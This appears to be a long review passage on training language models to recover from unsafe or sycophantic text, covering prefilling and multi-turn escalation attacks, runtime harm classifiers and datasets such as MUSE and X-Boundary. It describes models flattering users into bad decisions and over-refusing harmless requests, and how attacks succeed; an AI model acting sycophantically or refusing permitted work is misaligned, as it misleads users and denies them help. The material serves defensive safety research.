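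Starting again is wasteful if a model has written several pages of good code and one offensive comment. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to mark the unsafe passage, repeat it and write a replacement, while keeping the rest of the reply. They generated 128,000 questions and answers in which the harm could appear anywhere. When they supplied harmful openings to four small models, the models failed 61% to 77% of the time with ordinary instruction training and 5% to 6% of the time with the new training.

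This safety training also made answers to everyday requests worse, which the first paper had missed. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) compared a model trained on BSAFE's kind of data with a standard one on such requests, and a judge preferred the standard model's answers 71.8% of the time. They blamed generic, low-quality training answers. Their new data starts with good answers written by the model itself and inserts a harmful passage into each, so the correct continuation is already known. With this data, the model won 49.4% of comparisons. They also simplified the correction, so the model now states how many tokens to delete and carries on.

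They then let the model practise on its own output, with another language model as the safety judge. The rewards are:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe reply without deleting anything | +1 |
| Deletes a harmful passage and continues safely and usefully | +1 |
| Deletes a harmful passage but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Deletes a harmless passage | −0.5 |
| Leaves harm in the reply | −1 |

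These numbers set the probability of harm above which the model should delete a passage. If every correction succeeds and the rest of the reply is safe, deleting a passage that has probability p of being harmful earns an average reward of p − 0.5(1 − p), and keeping it earns (1 − p) − p. Deleting is better when p is above 3/7, or about 43%. A reply with a corrected mistake also earns as much as a reply without one, so the scheme does little to discourage mistakes that the model can reliably correct.

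The main test inserted harmful text into the middle of a reply. Five models with ordinary instruction training failed 68–81% of the time, and ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this only to 61–72%, as Qi and colleagues' explanation would predict. Supervised training on the new data reduced failures to 3–6%, and adding the reinforcement learning stage gave 3–7%, so nearly all of the improvement on this test came from the supervised examples. Practice on the model's own errors may help more when the model goes wrong by itself, but this test can't measure that because it supplies the harmful text.

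### Missing examples or weak learning?

Qi and colleagues attribute the problem to training data that lacks bad starts. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, argue that the training process is partly responsible. A model learns by following gradients, which show how each weight should change to make the training text more likely. According to the paper, tokens early in a reply produce stronger gradients than later ones because they affect everything that follows. Safety training would then remain incomplete for the later part of a reply even if the data were good.

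To find the unfinished parts, they look for "base-favored" tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. Most are punctuation, formatting and common words. At the start of a reply, they counted about 45 such tokens after harmful requests and 30 after harmless ones. Later in the reply, the counts fell to 35 and 25.

These counts are weak evidence for the theory. Each model's probabilities add up to one, so if the two models differ at all, the base model must give some tokens a higher probability than the trained model does. Finding such tokens shows that training changed the model, but doesn't show that it stopped too early. The counts are also highest at the start of the reply, where training worked best according to the theory. The paper attributes this to a conflict between the old and new preferences at that point, but that explanation makes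 the count hard to interpret as a measure of unfinished learning.

The method based on the theory does work, though. In a test, the researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B alongside its base model and lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favoured. With four harmful tokens supplied, the failure rate fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Lowering those scores in effect exaggerates whatever safety training changed, so it could work even if weak gradients played no part in the original problem. Running two models takes extra compute, so the researchers built the effect into the weights by training the model to imitate a teacher whose token scores were 1.2 times the safety-trained model's minus 0.2 times the base model's, with an additional penalty on base-favoured tokens after harmful requests.

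| Model | Failures on prefilled replies before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

Scores on general ability tests barely changed. Results differed between models, and almost any method looks good on Llama 2, so results from that model alone are weak evidence. Bach and colleagues also trained Llama 2 with Qi's recovery examples and measured a failure rate of 0.8%, which is too close to their own 0.5% to rank the two methods. The comparison doesn't favour their theory either. If late positions were inherently hard to train, 256 examples and a short training run should not have changed what the model does forty tokens into a reply. Missing examples are a simpler explanation, although weaker gradients may contribute.

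### Checking while the model writes

Any-Depth Alignment, the source of the 500-token test, intervenes while the model is running and doesn't change its weights. This makes it an alternative to recovery training and a useful benchmark for it. The chat template puts a short header before each of the model's replies to mark the start of the assistant's turn. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that repeating this header in the middle of a harmful reply often makes the model refuse. Their explanation is that ordinary safety training has repeatedly paired the header with refusals.

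The simpler version of the method pauses at regular intervals, for instance every 100 tokens, and makes a temporary copy of the reply. It adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software ends the reply with that refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and the model continues the reply. The other version feeds the header through the model and, without waiting for a refusal, reads the hidden state, the list of numbers the network computes internally at that point. A small classifier, trained once for each model, then decides whether the reply has become harmful.

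When Gemma 2 9B was supplied with 500 harmful tokens, the simpler version refused in 79% to 94% of cases and the classifier stopped at least 99.7%, compared with 47% to 61% for recovery training. The classifier stayed close to 100% with up to 2,500 tokens and across several model families, and it still worked after 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning. Each check took about 25 milliseconds, regardless of the reply's length. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts worded to sound dangerous. The recovery-trained Gemma refused 12.8% of the same prompts and the ordinary Gemma refused 14.0%, so recovery training hadn't made this model more cautious, although it did increase over-refusal on Llama 2.

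The method has practical limits. Some harmful text may reach the user before a check stops the reply, the classifier needs access to the model's internals, and anyone who runs an open model can switch the classifier off. The method also stops a reply without offering a better one, whereas a trained model can change course and continue to help.

The classifier can tell harmful replies from harmless ones using the network's hidden states, even while the model is continuing a harmful reply. Recovery training may therefore only have to teach the model to act on this distinction, not to recognise harm. That would help explain why so few examples had such a large effect, and why a little further training could undo it.

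### From one reply to a conversation

All the safety results above come from single requests with one reply each. Zhang, Chi and colleagues did use MT-Bench, a test with several turns, but it scores helpfulness in areas such as mathematics and writing. None of these experiments compares a model's safety at the first turn with its safety at the tenth or fiftieth, so the claim that recovery examples reduce drift is an inference.

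The comparison is reasonable, since a model in a conversation that has gone wrong also has to depart from its own bad text. Deleting mistakes might also help indirectly. If the software removes the discarded text from the stored conversation too, that text won't be in the model's input at the next turn, so the model can't imitate it.

This training may not carry over to long conversations, partly because of their length. Within a single reply, models trained to recover from bad starts of up to 100 tokens did so only about half the time when the bad start was 500 tokens long. A long conversation contains many thousands of tokens, and much of the bad material may have appeared far earlier.

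The header is another cue that can make a model reconsider in the middle of a reply. The chat template inserts it before every reply, so each turn of a conversation already includes this cue. If it were enough, the model would tend to recover on the turn after an unsafe reply. Yet in the medication test described earlier, most of the unsafe replies at the third turn came in conversations that already contained an unsafe reply. Some of those conversations may have been harder from the start, but the result suggests that failures across turns also have causes that recovery examples don't address, such as a user who keeps pressing or a premise that both sides have come to accept.

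What counts as a recovery also depends on the kind of conversation. When a user asks for dangerous instructions, refusing at any point is a good ending. In a case like Allan Brooks's, there is no such request, and by the third week a reset could not have erased what he had already read and acted on. Training for that situation would need examples where the context already contains several bad turns and the next reply openly takes them back.

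## Can a model recover once a conversation has already gone wrong?

A training example for recovery can span a whole conversation instead of a single reply. The context contains several unsafe replies attributed to the model, and training makes the model more likely to respond safely in the next one.

### Building the example

Suppose a user wants to quit their job and sell soup by post. They explain in their first message that each box will sell for £6 and cost £7.50 to make and deliver. The chatbot calls this a brilliant price that will win customers. When the user worries about losing money, it answers that growth will take care of the losses, and in its third reply it calls the user a born entrepreneur. The user then writes that they are resigning on Friday and asks for help with the letter. A developer could write the fourth reply like this:

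> I can help with the letter, but I don't think you should send it yet, because I was wrong to encourage this plan. Each box costs you £7.50 and sells for £6, so you lose £1.50 on each one. I said growth would fix that, but more orders will increase your losses unless you cut your costs or raise your price. Before you give up your salary, you could try selling twenty boxes at £10 to see how many people order again.

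Training minimises

−log π(r₄ | s, u₁, r₁, u₂, r₂, u₃, r₃, u₄),

where r₄ is the correction. The three flattering replies serve only as context, because training on every reply would also teach the model to write the flattery. Preference optimisation can use the same conversation by pairing the correction with a fourth helping of praise and marking the correction as better.

The correction identifies the wrong claim and gives a reason the user can check against their own figures. It also addresses the decision they are about to make. After three enthusiastic answers, a reply that only sounded more cautious would give the user little reason to believe it. A refusal wouldn't help either, since there is nothing wrong with asking for a resignation letter.

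If every conversation in the dataset has three favourable replies followed by a retraction, a model can learn to retract after any three favourable replies, whether or not they were right. The data also needs conversations in which the plan was sound and the right fourth reply just helps with the letter. The mistakes should start at different turns and concern different subjects, so that the model can't rely on a fixed pattern.

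In the recovery examples for single replies, the refusal often began mid-sentence, which no human writer would do. A correction between turns starts where a reply normally starts, so people can write it naturally, but the mistake is harder to find. A classifier can often recognise dangerous instructions from a fragment, whereas a promise that growth will take care of the losses isn't alarming by itself. A model can tell that the promise is wrong only by checking it against the two prices in the first message.

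### Early mistakes in ordinary tasks

Models also have trouble dropping an early mistake when nothing dangerous is at stake. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) used simulated conversations to compare how well 15 models did on six kinds of task when they received full instructions at once and when the user supplied them over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average in the longer conversations, according to the abstract, although a figure caption gives 35%. The models often guessed details that the user hadn't yet provided, produced a complete answer too soon and then relied on it too heavily.

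Laban and colleagues measured both aptitude, which is how well a model does in its best runs, and unreliability, which is the gap between its best and worst runs. When instructions arrived piecemeal, aptitude fell somewhat, while unreliability rose a lot. For example, a model might score between 80 and 90 with full instructions, but between 40 and 85 with piecemeal ones. It can still do the task nearly as well as before, but it often doesn't. This is mildly encouraging for recovery training, which would only have to teach the model to get back to a task it can already do.

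These models date from May 2025 or earlier, so the size of the drop may not hold for current ones. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey from the same period, also found that most models build on a false premise once it enters the context, whether it came from the model or the user. The survey described designing models that can identify such mistakes and accept corrections as an open problem.

In later work, *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) accept the drop but dispute its cause. They argue that the model can do the task but has misread what the user wants, and they report that their method for addressing this significantly reduced the drop across a range of models.

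The training needed depends on which explanation is right. A model that has misunderstood a request needs to ask questions or revise its interpretation, and practice at retracting errors won't help if it doesn't detect that it has made one. But misunderstanding can't explain the soup conversation, because the user stated both prices clearly and the chatbot had all the information it needed to object. Experiments on ordinary tasks are therefore good evidence that models rely too much on their own earlier replies, but weaker evidence about why they keep flattering someone.

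Developers could also repair the conversation history instead of changing the model. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), a paper on locating the errors that derail a conversation, cites research in which removing all of the assistant's earlier replies from the context sometimes didn't make the conversation worse. The paper concludes that models may give past mistakes too much weight. Without the three flattering replies in its context, a model might well judge the soup plan on its merits. But the user has already read the praise, and the model couldn't tell them what it was taking back.

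### Claude and the mistakes of older models

In December 2025, Anthropic published results for the Claude 4.5 models on conversations about suicide and self-harm, and on conversations that may have been sycophantic. The table shows how often each model responded appropriately, except for the last column, which shows how often it corrected course. Haiku 4.5's score on ordinary conversations comes from a later Anthropic document.

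| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Ordinary multi-turn conversations | Prefilled, suicide and self-harm | Prefilled, possibly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% | – |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% | 16.5% |
| Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% | 10% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 99.3% | 90% | – | 37% |

The first three columns concern suicide and self-harm. In the ordinary conversations, the tested model wrote all of its own replies. To pass, it had to avoid giving dangerous information and also meet the graders' other criteria, such as asking clarifying questions and offering resources without being overbearing.

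Part of the fall from the first column to the second is what you would expect from a longer test, even without drift. A model with a 98.6% chance of behaving appropriately on each turn would get through ten turns without a fault in about 87% of conversations, close to Opus 4.5's 86%. At 97.2% per turn, Opus 4.1 would do so in about 75%, well above its actual 56%. This arithmetic can't show that Opus 4.1 drifted and Opus 4.5 didn't, because ten turns is only an illustration and the two tests require different things of the model.

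For the prefilled test, Anthropic used real conversations that people had shared through Claude's feedback button. The users had described suicidal thoughts or other mental health struggles, and older Claude models had sometimes responded badly. Anthropic considers this test harder than an ordinary conversation because the model tends to stay consistent with the earlier replies.

Opus 4.5 nevertheless did five percentage points better on the prefilled test than on the ordinary one. That difference is well within the margin of error, and a bad history is unlikely to have helped the model. The two tests also used different conversations, and in the ordinary one a single poor reply at any point could spoil the result. Opus 4.1's results are more informative, because it failed in nearly two-thirds of the prefilled conversations although it handled almost every single message well.

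The last column uses the same technique, but Anthropic chose the conversations differently. It took a broad set of older conversations without filtering for inappropriate replies, which implies that it did filter the suicide and self-harm conversations. Some of the conversations in the broad set may therefore have contained little or no sycophancy to correct. If only 40% needed correction, for instance, Opus 4.5's 10% would mean that it corrected a quarter of those, and Haiku 4.5's 37% would mean that it corrected nearly all of them. So these scores can't be compared directly with the 91%. The ranking of the three models is more meaningful, provided they all continued the same conversations.

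Another test of sycophancy gave much better results. One Claude model acted out a worrying scenario with the tested model over dozens of exchanges, and a second model graded the transcript. All three 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions. So Opus 4.5 can be much less likely than Opus 4.1 to start flattering a user, yet still be poor at stopping once the flattery is in its context. For someone in Allan Brooks's position, a low chance of starting is more valuable, but it offers little protection in a conversation that has already gone wrong with an older model.

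### Warmth and pushback

Anthropic attributes the low scores to a trade-off between a model's warmth and its willingness to contradict people. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, and testers sometimes felt the model did so too much. Anthropic reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5, which it thinks probably explains why Opus 4.5 corrected course less often.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 conversations contain flattery that the model should take back. One model corrects 10% of these and wrongly objects in 1% of the other 900, so it makes 10 justified corrections and 9 unjustified ones. A second model corrects 37% but wrongly objects in 5% of the other 900, so it makes 37 justified corrections and 45 unjustified ones, which means most of its objections are mistaken. The 1% and 5% rates are invented, but they illustrate how a model can do better on a recovery test and still annoy its users.

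Making a model more willing to object in general raises both numbers, so it involves a trade-off. A developer can avoid that trade-off by improving the model's judgement about when to object. The soup seller needs someone to notice that £7.50 is more than £6, and a warm reply can point that out as well as a cold one. Recovery examples that include both sound and bad plans are meant to train this judgement, whereas a general preference for pushback may only change the model's manner.

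Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of three models that differ in other ways. It is also incomplete, because Opus 4.5 did very well on the prefilled conversations about suicide and self-harm despite its gentler manner. Perhaps the model readily changes course when it recognises a crisis, but not when the only problem is that it has been too agreeable. Warmth is also compatible with safety in a crisis, since the right reply expresses concern and directs the user to help, whereas correcting flattery means disappointing the user.

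Lack of practice could be another reason. A model that rarely becomes sycophantic during reinforcement learning gets few chances to learn how to stop, as with bad openings to a single reply. But Haiku 4.5, which also did very well in the simulated scenarios, corrected course more than three times as often as Opus 4.5, so lack of practice can't easily explain the difference between them. Experiments that deliberately make a model warmer, which belong with character training, test the supposed trade-off more directly.

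### Newer models and better training

The rise from 36% for Opus 4.1 to 91% for Opus 4.5 is large, but the figures don't show which change in training caused it. Anthropic describes its methods only in general terms. During reinforcement learning, it rewards appropriate answers, judged using people's preferences and data based on its own ideas about Claude's character. It also suggests that the newer models are better at acknowledging users' beliefs without reinforcing them. None of this shows that it trained the models on corrective turns. Newer models can also differ in pre-training data and general ability, and a more capable model might recognize that a conversation has gone wrong without specific training.

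The choice of conversations may also exaggerate the gain. If Anthropic selected them because older models had responded badly, the test will be especially hard for models that resemble those older ones. Opus 4.1 might have done better on conversations that had gone wrong with an unrelated chatbot.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing, notes that the December post originally gave Opus 4.5's score on the prefilled test as 70%, which was the score of an earlier version of the same model. The final version scored 91%, so recovery can improve by about 20 percentage points during a single model's development. Without a description of what changed between the versions, however, other developers can't learn much from the improvement.

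To test properly whether recovery examples help, researchers would train two copies of the same model, one on conversations that go wrong and end with a correction, and the other on an equal number of conversations that go well throughout. They would then give both copies new prefilled conversations containing different kinds of mistakes made by other models, and measure how often each copy recovers. They would also count unnecessary retractions in harmless conversations. If only the first copy recovered more often than before, the improvement would be due to the recovery examples.

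### New graders and system prompts in 2026

The system card for Opus 4.6 described the ordinary multi-turn tests in more detail. Anthropic's policy experts specify a simulated user's aims and tactics, and a Claude model plays that user, varying the tone and circumstances. The tests covered 98 scenarios in ten areas of risk, with ten conversations for each. On suicide and self-harm, Opus 4.6 responded appropriately in 82% of conversations (±11 points), compared with 86% for Opus 4.5. On the prefilled test, Opus 4.6 did best of the models compared, but its lead over Opus 4.5 was within the margin of error.

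Margins of that size imply about 50 conversations per model, which would be five scenarios with ten conversations each. Conversations from the same scenario probably resemble one another, so the true uncertainty may be larger than the published margins. A four-point difference between two models is almost no evidence that one is better than the other.

Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately in 98% of the ordinary conversations and scored similarly to Opus 4.6 on the prefilled test. Anthropic's experts then read the transcripts and found new faults that the automatic grading had missed. The model sometimes mentioned crisis services late or not at all, presented itself as an alternative to a helpline, or agreed with users' fears about seeking help. Anthropic changed the system prompt for its own chat service, and further tests suggested that these faults had become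 about as rare as in Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic also changed the grader to look for these problems. It retested the two 4.6 models for the system card of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 fell from 82% to 64% and Sonnet 4.6 from 98% to 76%, while Mythos Preview scored 94%. The older models' scores fell because the grader was stricter, not because the models had become less safe. Sonnet 4.6's 22-point drop is about three-quarters of the 30-point gap between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 on ordinary conversations, so Anthropic's scores from 2025 and 2026 shouldn't be read as a single trend.

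The high score for Mythos Preview didn't carry over to the models that followed. In the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledged some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It had largely dealt with them by changing the system prompt and was working on fixes in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, shows how much that prompt matters. It gives these results for ordinary multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm:

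| Model | Without a system prompt | With the prompt used on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 63% | 90% |
| Opus 5 | 69% | 90% |
| Fable 5 | 58% | 100% |
| Fable 5.1 | 60% | 94% |

The prompt raised Fable 5.1's score by 34 points. The weights stayed the same, unlike in a comparison between generations, so this is good evidence that the instructions caused the improvement. Fable 5.1's score in multi-turn conversations about child safety also rose, from 84% to 100%. However, Anthropic had revised the prompt to address weaknesses found in its own testing, so the gain may be smaller on problems it hadn't anticipated. Instructions can also lose influence as a conversation grows, as Li and colleagues found with much older models. Companies that build their own products on Claude don't get the prompt automatically, and Anthropic advises them to add similar safeguards.

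These later results come from conversations in which the model wrote its own replies. For suicide and self-harm, Anthropic's cards for Mythos Preview and Fable 5.1 report results for single messages and ordinary conversations but not for the prefilled test, so they don't show whether the improvement in recovery from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 continued in these models.

Anthropic's reviewers also noticed that in some long conversations, Fable 5.1 took a sound position and later relaxed it. A recovery example that ends with the correction gives a model no practice at handling the user's objections. The soup seller may well reply that the chatbot loved the plan ten minutes ago, or that everyone doubts entrepreneurs at first. To prepare a model for that, the example would have to continue for several more turns, with the user arguing back and the model staying kind without returning to its earlier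 praise.

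## Does fine-tuning on whole conversations help, and is it necessary?

Multi-turn safety data is mostly meant to keep conversations from going wrong, whereas recovery examples begin after one already has. It consists of training conversations of several turns in which the model's replies show the desired safe behaviour, so the model can learn to recognise where a conversation is heading. The most widely used datasets cover deliberate escalation, so they provide little evidence about unprompted drift.

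### Making the conversations

Developers usually start with a list of harmful requests. One language model plays a user who pursues each request over several messages, and another model replies. The developers find the turn where the replies should change course, write a safe reply there, and mix the results with ordinary conversations so that the trained model doesn't treat every long conversation as suspect.

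SafeMTData, an early public dataset, contains 1,680 such conversations. In *X-Teaming*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) released XGuard-Train, which has 30,000 conversations based on 10,000 harmful requests in 13 risk categories. They replaced the harmful replies that the simulated user had succeeded in getting with refusals. Conversations in both datasets average about five turns, so a model trained on either gets almost no practice with conversations anywhere near fifty turns long.

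The conversations also reflect the model that wrote the replies. A different model trained on them learns from histories it might never have produced, much like those in a prefilled conversation.

### Choosing the turn

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to help him write an apology to his former partner. In his second message he says she has blocked him and asks whether she can still see his old messages. In the third he asks for a message he can send her from a new account, posing as one of her school friends, to find out where she works. In the fourth he asks for an excuse to turn up there.

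The model should change course at the third message, for example with this reply:

> I won't help you pose as her friend. She has blocked you, which means she doesn't want to hear from you, and tricking her into saying where she works could frighten her. If you need to return her things, you could ask someone you both know to arrange it.

If a dataset places the refusal at the first message, the model learns to turn away people who want to apologise. The second message is less clear, and a good reply would answer the question and add that blocking someone is a request to be left alone. Refusing there would turn away many people who are only upset and curious. A model that wrongly refuses just 2% of harmless messages will interrupt about 64% of harmless 50-turn conversations at least once.

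If the refusal comes only in the fourth reply, training on every reply also teaches the model to write the earlier impersonation, so it learns to comply first and object afterwards. Training on the fourth reply alone avoids this but does not directly prevent the third reply.

Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MUSE*, automated the choice of turn. Their training method, MUSE-D, begins with a simulated user who tries many continuations from the same point in a conversation. The risk at that point is

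number of continuations that end in an unsafe reply / number of continuations tried.

A turn's risk is the proportion of its continuations that end badly, so if 12 of 20 do, the risk is 0.6. Turns with a risk above a threshold become training examples, even if the model's reply at that turn contained nothing harmful. (The paper gives the threshold as 5, but a proportion can't exceed 1, so the value used in practice is unclear.) A language model then writes a safer reply for each chosen turn.

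This finds turns where an early change of course could prevent later harm, but it can also lead to over-refusal. The risk figure estimates how often a hostile user who reaches a given turn will succeed, not how likely a user at that turn is to be hostile. If 10,000 harmless users and 50 hostile ones ask the same question, only about 0.5% of them are hostile, even if most of those 50 would go on to succeed. The model that writes the safer reply is also shown the harmful request that the simulated user is working towards. A chatbot in a real conversation doesn't have that request to go on, so it may learn to be wary of the innocent question itself.

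Yan and colleagues generated training conversations with Llama 3 8B, used them to train that model and two others, and tested all three on harmful requests from a separate collection. The table shows attack success rates for three kinds of automated multi-turn attack. The last is the team's own, which they also used to produce the training data.

| Model | Before training | Standard preference training | MUSE-D |
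|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.0%, 14.0%, 36.0% | 1.0%, 4.0%, 3.5% | 0.0%, 1.0%, 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11.0%, 13.0%, 44.5% | 3.5%, 4.5%, 7.0% | 3.0%, 4.0%, 5.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.0%, 57.0%, 78.5% | 20.0%, 38.5%, 54.5% | 16.5%, 14.5%, 47.5% |

The paper's claimed reduction of up to 24% compared with standard preference training comes from one of the nine comparisons, in which attack success against Qwen fell from 38.5% to 14.5%, or 24 percentage points. In the other eight, MUSE-D's advantage was between 0.5 and 7 points. The results are all multiples of half a point, which suggests that each test used 200 conversations. If so, the smallest gains amount to a single conversation.

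Standard preference training achieved most of the improvement for the two Llama models. MUSE-D may still be better, since it did at least slightly better in every comparison, but outside that one result there is little evidence that its choice of turns matters. The extra turns also add training examples, so a fair test would give the standard method an equal number.

The same data was much less effective for Qwen than for Llama 3 8B, the model that had helped to produce it. The success rate of the team's own attack fell from 36.0% to 1.5% against Llama 3 8B, but only from 78.5% to 47.5% against Qwen. Qwen was more vulnerable to begin with, but the gap is consistent with the concern that conversations written around one model may make little sense when used to train another.

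Yan and colleagues tested helpfulness on mathematics, general knowledge, science and conversation. Scores on the first three barely changed, except that Qwen fell two points in mathematics. On MT-Bench, the conversation test, Llama 3 8B fell from 7.14 to 6.71 out of 10. The most likely side effect of intervening early is that the model refuses innocent questions, and none of these tests measures how often that happens.

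### Imitating safe replies or comparing them with unsafe ones

A developer can train the model to imitate a safe reply to a conversation, or use preference pairs to train it to favour that reply over an unsafe one to the same history. Red Queen Guard, an early defence against deliberate escalation, used preference pairs.

With h for the history, r⁺ for the safe reply and r⁻ for the unsafe one, direct preference optimisation minimises

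−log σ( β log [π(r⁺ | h) / π_ref(r⁺ | h)] − β log [π(r⁻ | h) / π_ref(r⁻ | h)] ),

where π_ref is the frozen copy of the original model, β controls how strongly the model responds to the comparison, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose training makes the safe reply four times as likely and the unsafe reply a quarter as likely. With β at 0.4, the value in Yan and colleagues' experiments, the loss falls from 0.69 to about 0.29.

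Preference training rewards the difference between the safe and unsafe replies, so its loss can fall even as both become less likely. For example, the loss is the same whether the safe reply becomes half as likely and the unsafe one falls to a thirty-second of its old probability, or the safe reply stays as likely as before and the unsafe one falls to a sixteenth. When both become less likely, what the model writes instead depends on how it generalises. Imitation always makes the safe reply more likely, but it gives the model no example of a reply to avoid.

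Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, compared imitation with preference training on data built from SafeMTData's 1,680 conversations. For imitation they used the dataset's safe replies, and for preference training they added harmful replies to the same user messages. The table also includes their own method, X-Boundary. Each cell gives the average attack success rate across three multi-turn attacks, then the average over-refusal rate across four sets of harmless prompts.

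| Model | Before training | Imitation | Preference pairs | X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.2% / 9.4% | 9.3% / 37.2% | 12.2% / 26.7% | 9.2% / 14.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.2% / 8.2% | 15.0% / 46.7% | 24.7% / 22.8% | 13.7% / 11.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2% / 12.1% | 25.8% / 45.9% | 30.5% / 30.5% | 14.5% / 19.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 57.0% / 4.8% | 26.0% / 47.2% | 43.8% / 7.9% | 14.0% / 7.8% |

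Imitation gave lower attack success than preference pairs on all four models, but it also caused much more over-refusal. After imitation training, three of the models refused almost half the harmless prompts. These prompts often mention a sensitive subject, such as the effects of methamphetamine on the body, so the rates would be lower in everyday use. The refusals still suggest that the models had learned to avoid sensitive subjects as much as harmful requests.

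Over-refusal also makes the safety results hard to interpret. If Qwen 2.5 14B had learned only to refuse 47% of sensitive requests at random, and each attack depended on a single reply, attack success would fall from 57% to about 30%, close to the 26% that imitation achieved. Real attackers get several chances, so random refusals would help less. But some of the apparent improvement in safety is probably just a general reluctance to answer.

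The comparison doesn't show that preference optimisation inherently causes less over-refusal. A developer could reach a different balance by adding more ordinary conversations to the imitation data or training longer on the preference pairs. Lu and colleagues tracked X-Boundary and the other methods during training and found that attack success fell steadily as over-refusal rose, so a single pair of figures describes a method at only one point in this trade-off.

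### Separating harmful requests from sensitive ones

Lu and colleagues traced over-refusal to the models' hidden states. After ordinary safety training, the states for harmful exchanges overlapped with those for harmless questions on similar subjects. A method that disrupts the harmful states will therefore disrupt some of the harmless ones too.

X-Boundary trains on the hidden states directly. Write R_old(x) for the original model's hidden state on a text x, and R_new(x) for the state in the model under training. The method combines three losses:

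- Erase: max(0, cos(R_new(x), R_old(x))) for harmful questions with harmful answers. The cosine measures how closely two states point in the same direction, and it is zero when they are at right angles. This loss moves the model away from the state in which it used to answer.
- Retain: the distance between R_new(x) and R_old(x) for ordinary conversations, borderline harmless questions and suitable refusals. This keeps useful behaviour in place.
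- Separate: max(0, cos(R_new(refusal), R_old(borderline))) for pairs made of a refusal and a borderline harmless question. Erased harmful states tend to end up near refusals, so moving refusals away from borderline questions leaves a gap between harmful and harmless exchanges.

Training begins with most of the weight on erasing and separating, then shifts it towards retaining.

The method needed only 500 borderline questions with helpful answers. In a test on Qwen 2.5 7B, the average over-refusal rate was 31.0% without them, 19.4% with them, and 11.9% when the separation loss was also added. Average attack success rose slightly with these additions, from 11.0% to 13.7%.

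The borderline questions, which a language model had written, reduced over-refusal mainly on similar prompts. Over-refusal fell sharply on the two test sets written by a language model, but on the two written by people, it fell by 2.4 points on one and rose by 2.3 on the other. The separation loss reduced over-refusal on both human-written sets. A few hundred synthetic harmless examples may therefore not prevent over-refusal with real users.

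All four over-refusal tests use single prompts, although the training concerns conversations. A model could pass them and still refuse the same harmless question after five messages on a sensitive subject. This failure is more likely to affect a novelist who has discussed a murder plot for an hour than someone who asks one question about crime fiction. The models in the table also date from 2023 and 2024. On two newer reasoning models, X-Boundary substantially reduced the success rates of two of the attacks, but 27% to 43.5% of attempts still succeeded.

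### Protection against unfamiliar attacks

A defence is useful only if it works against tactics that aren't in the training data, because people who escalate conversations can change their approach. Nobody can collect every approach in advance.

Lu and colleagues' experiments allow a partial test. In one, they trained Qwen 2.5 7B to erase harmful hidden states, first with single requests alone and then with the multi-turn data added. SafeMTData and one of the three attacks come from the same researchers.

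| Test | Before training | Single requests | Single requests and conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack by SafeMTData's designers | 76.0% | 63.0% | 15.5% |
| Attack from the Red Queen project | 39.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Third attack | 62.0% | 30.0% | 12.0% |
| Average over-refusal | 8.2% | 12.4% | 31.0% |

Fine-tuning on conversations improved protection against all three attacks, including the two that had no part in producing the data. It lowered the success rate by 47.5 points on the related attack, but by only 6 and 18 points on the other two. Fine-tuning on single requests had already achieved most of the reduction on those two, so conversation data had less room to help and was also less necessary.

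This is the most direct evidence here that conversation data helps, but it has two weaknesses. The version with conversations had more training data, so additional harmful examples of any kind might have produced part of the gain. It also refused far more harmless prompts, and refusing more often would lower attack success even if its judgement were no better. A stronger experiment would give the other version an equal amount of new single-turn data and compare the two at the same over-refusal rate.

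The same pattern appears with larger datasets. Rahman and colleagues found that training data from one family of attacks protected models far better against that family than against another. *TRACE*, an August 2026 paper (not the one of the same name discussed below), retested six existing defences on seven kinds of multi-turn attack. Against the strongest defence, 31.4% of attempts still succeeded, compared with 74.9% against an undefended model.

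Some protection from training on conversations carries over even to attacks that use a single prompt. Without training on such attacks, MUSE-D reduced the success rate of one kind from 80.0% to 42.5% against Llama 3 8B, but the rate stayed at about 75% against Qwen 2.5 7B. This suggests that training on conversations can strengthen refusal in general, but that developers can't count on this for every model.

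An obvious response is to make the training data more varied. Developers can include several kinds of escalation, vary when the harmful aim appears, and keep at least one kind of escalation out of training to use in tests. They would still be guessing which differences matter, so a method that needs no conversations at all would be valuable if it worked.

### Training on single requests

The October 2026 paper *TRACE* takes this approach, using 400 pairs of safe and harmful replies to single requests. The idea is that different conversations can lead to similar harmful answers. If training makes those answers unlikely enough after a direct request, some of that protection may remain when the same aim emerges over several turns. The method changes ordinary preference training in three ways.

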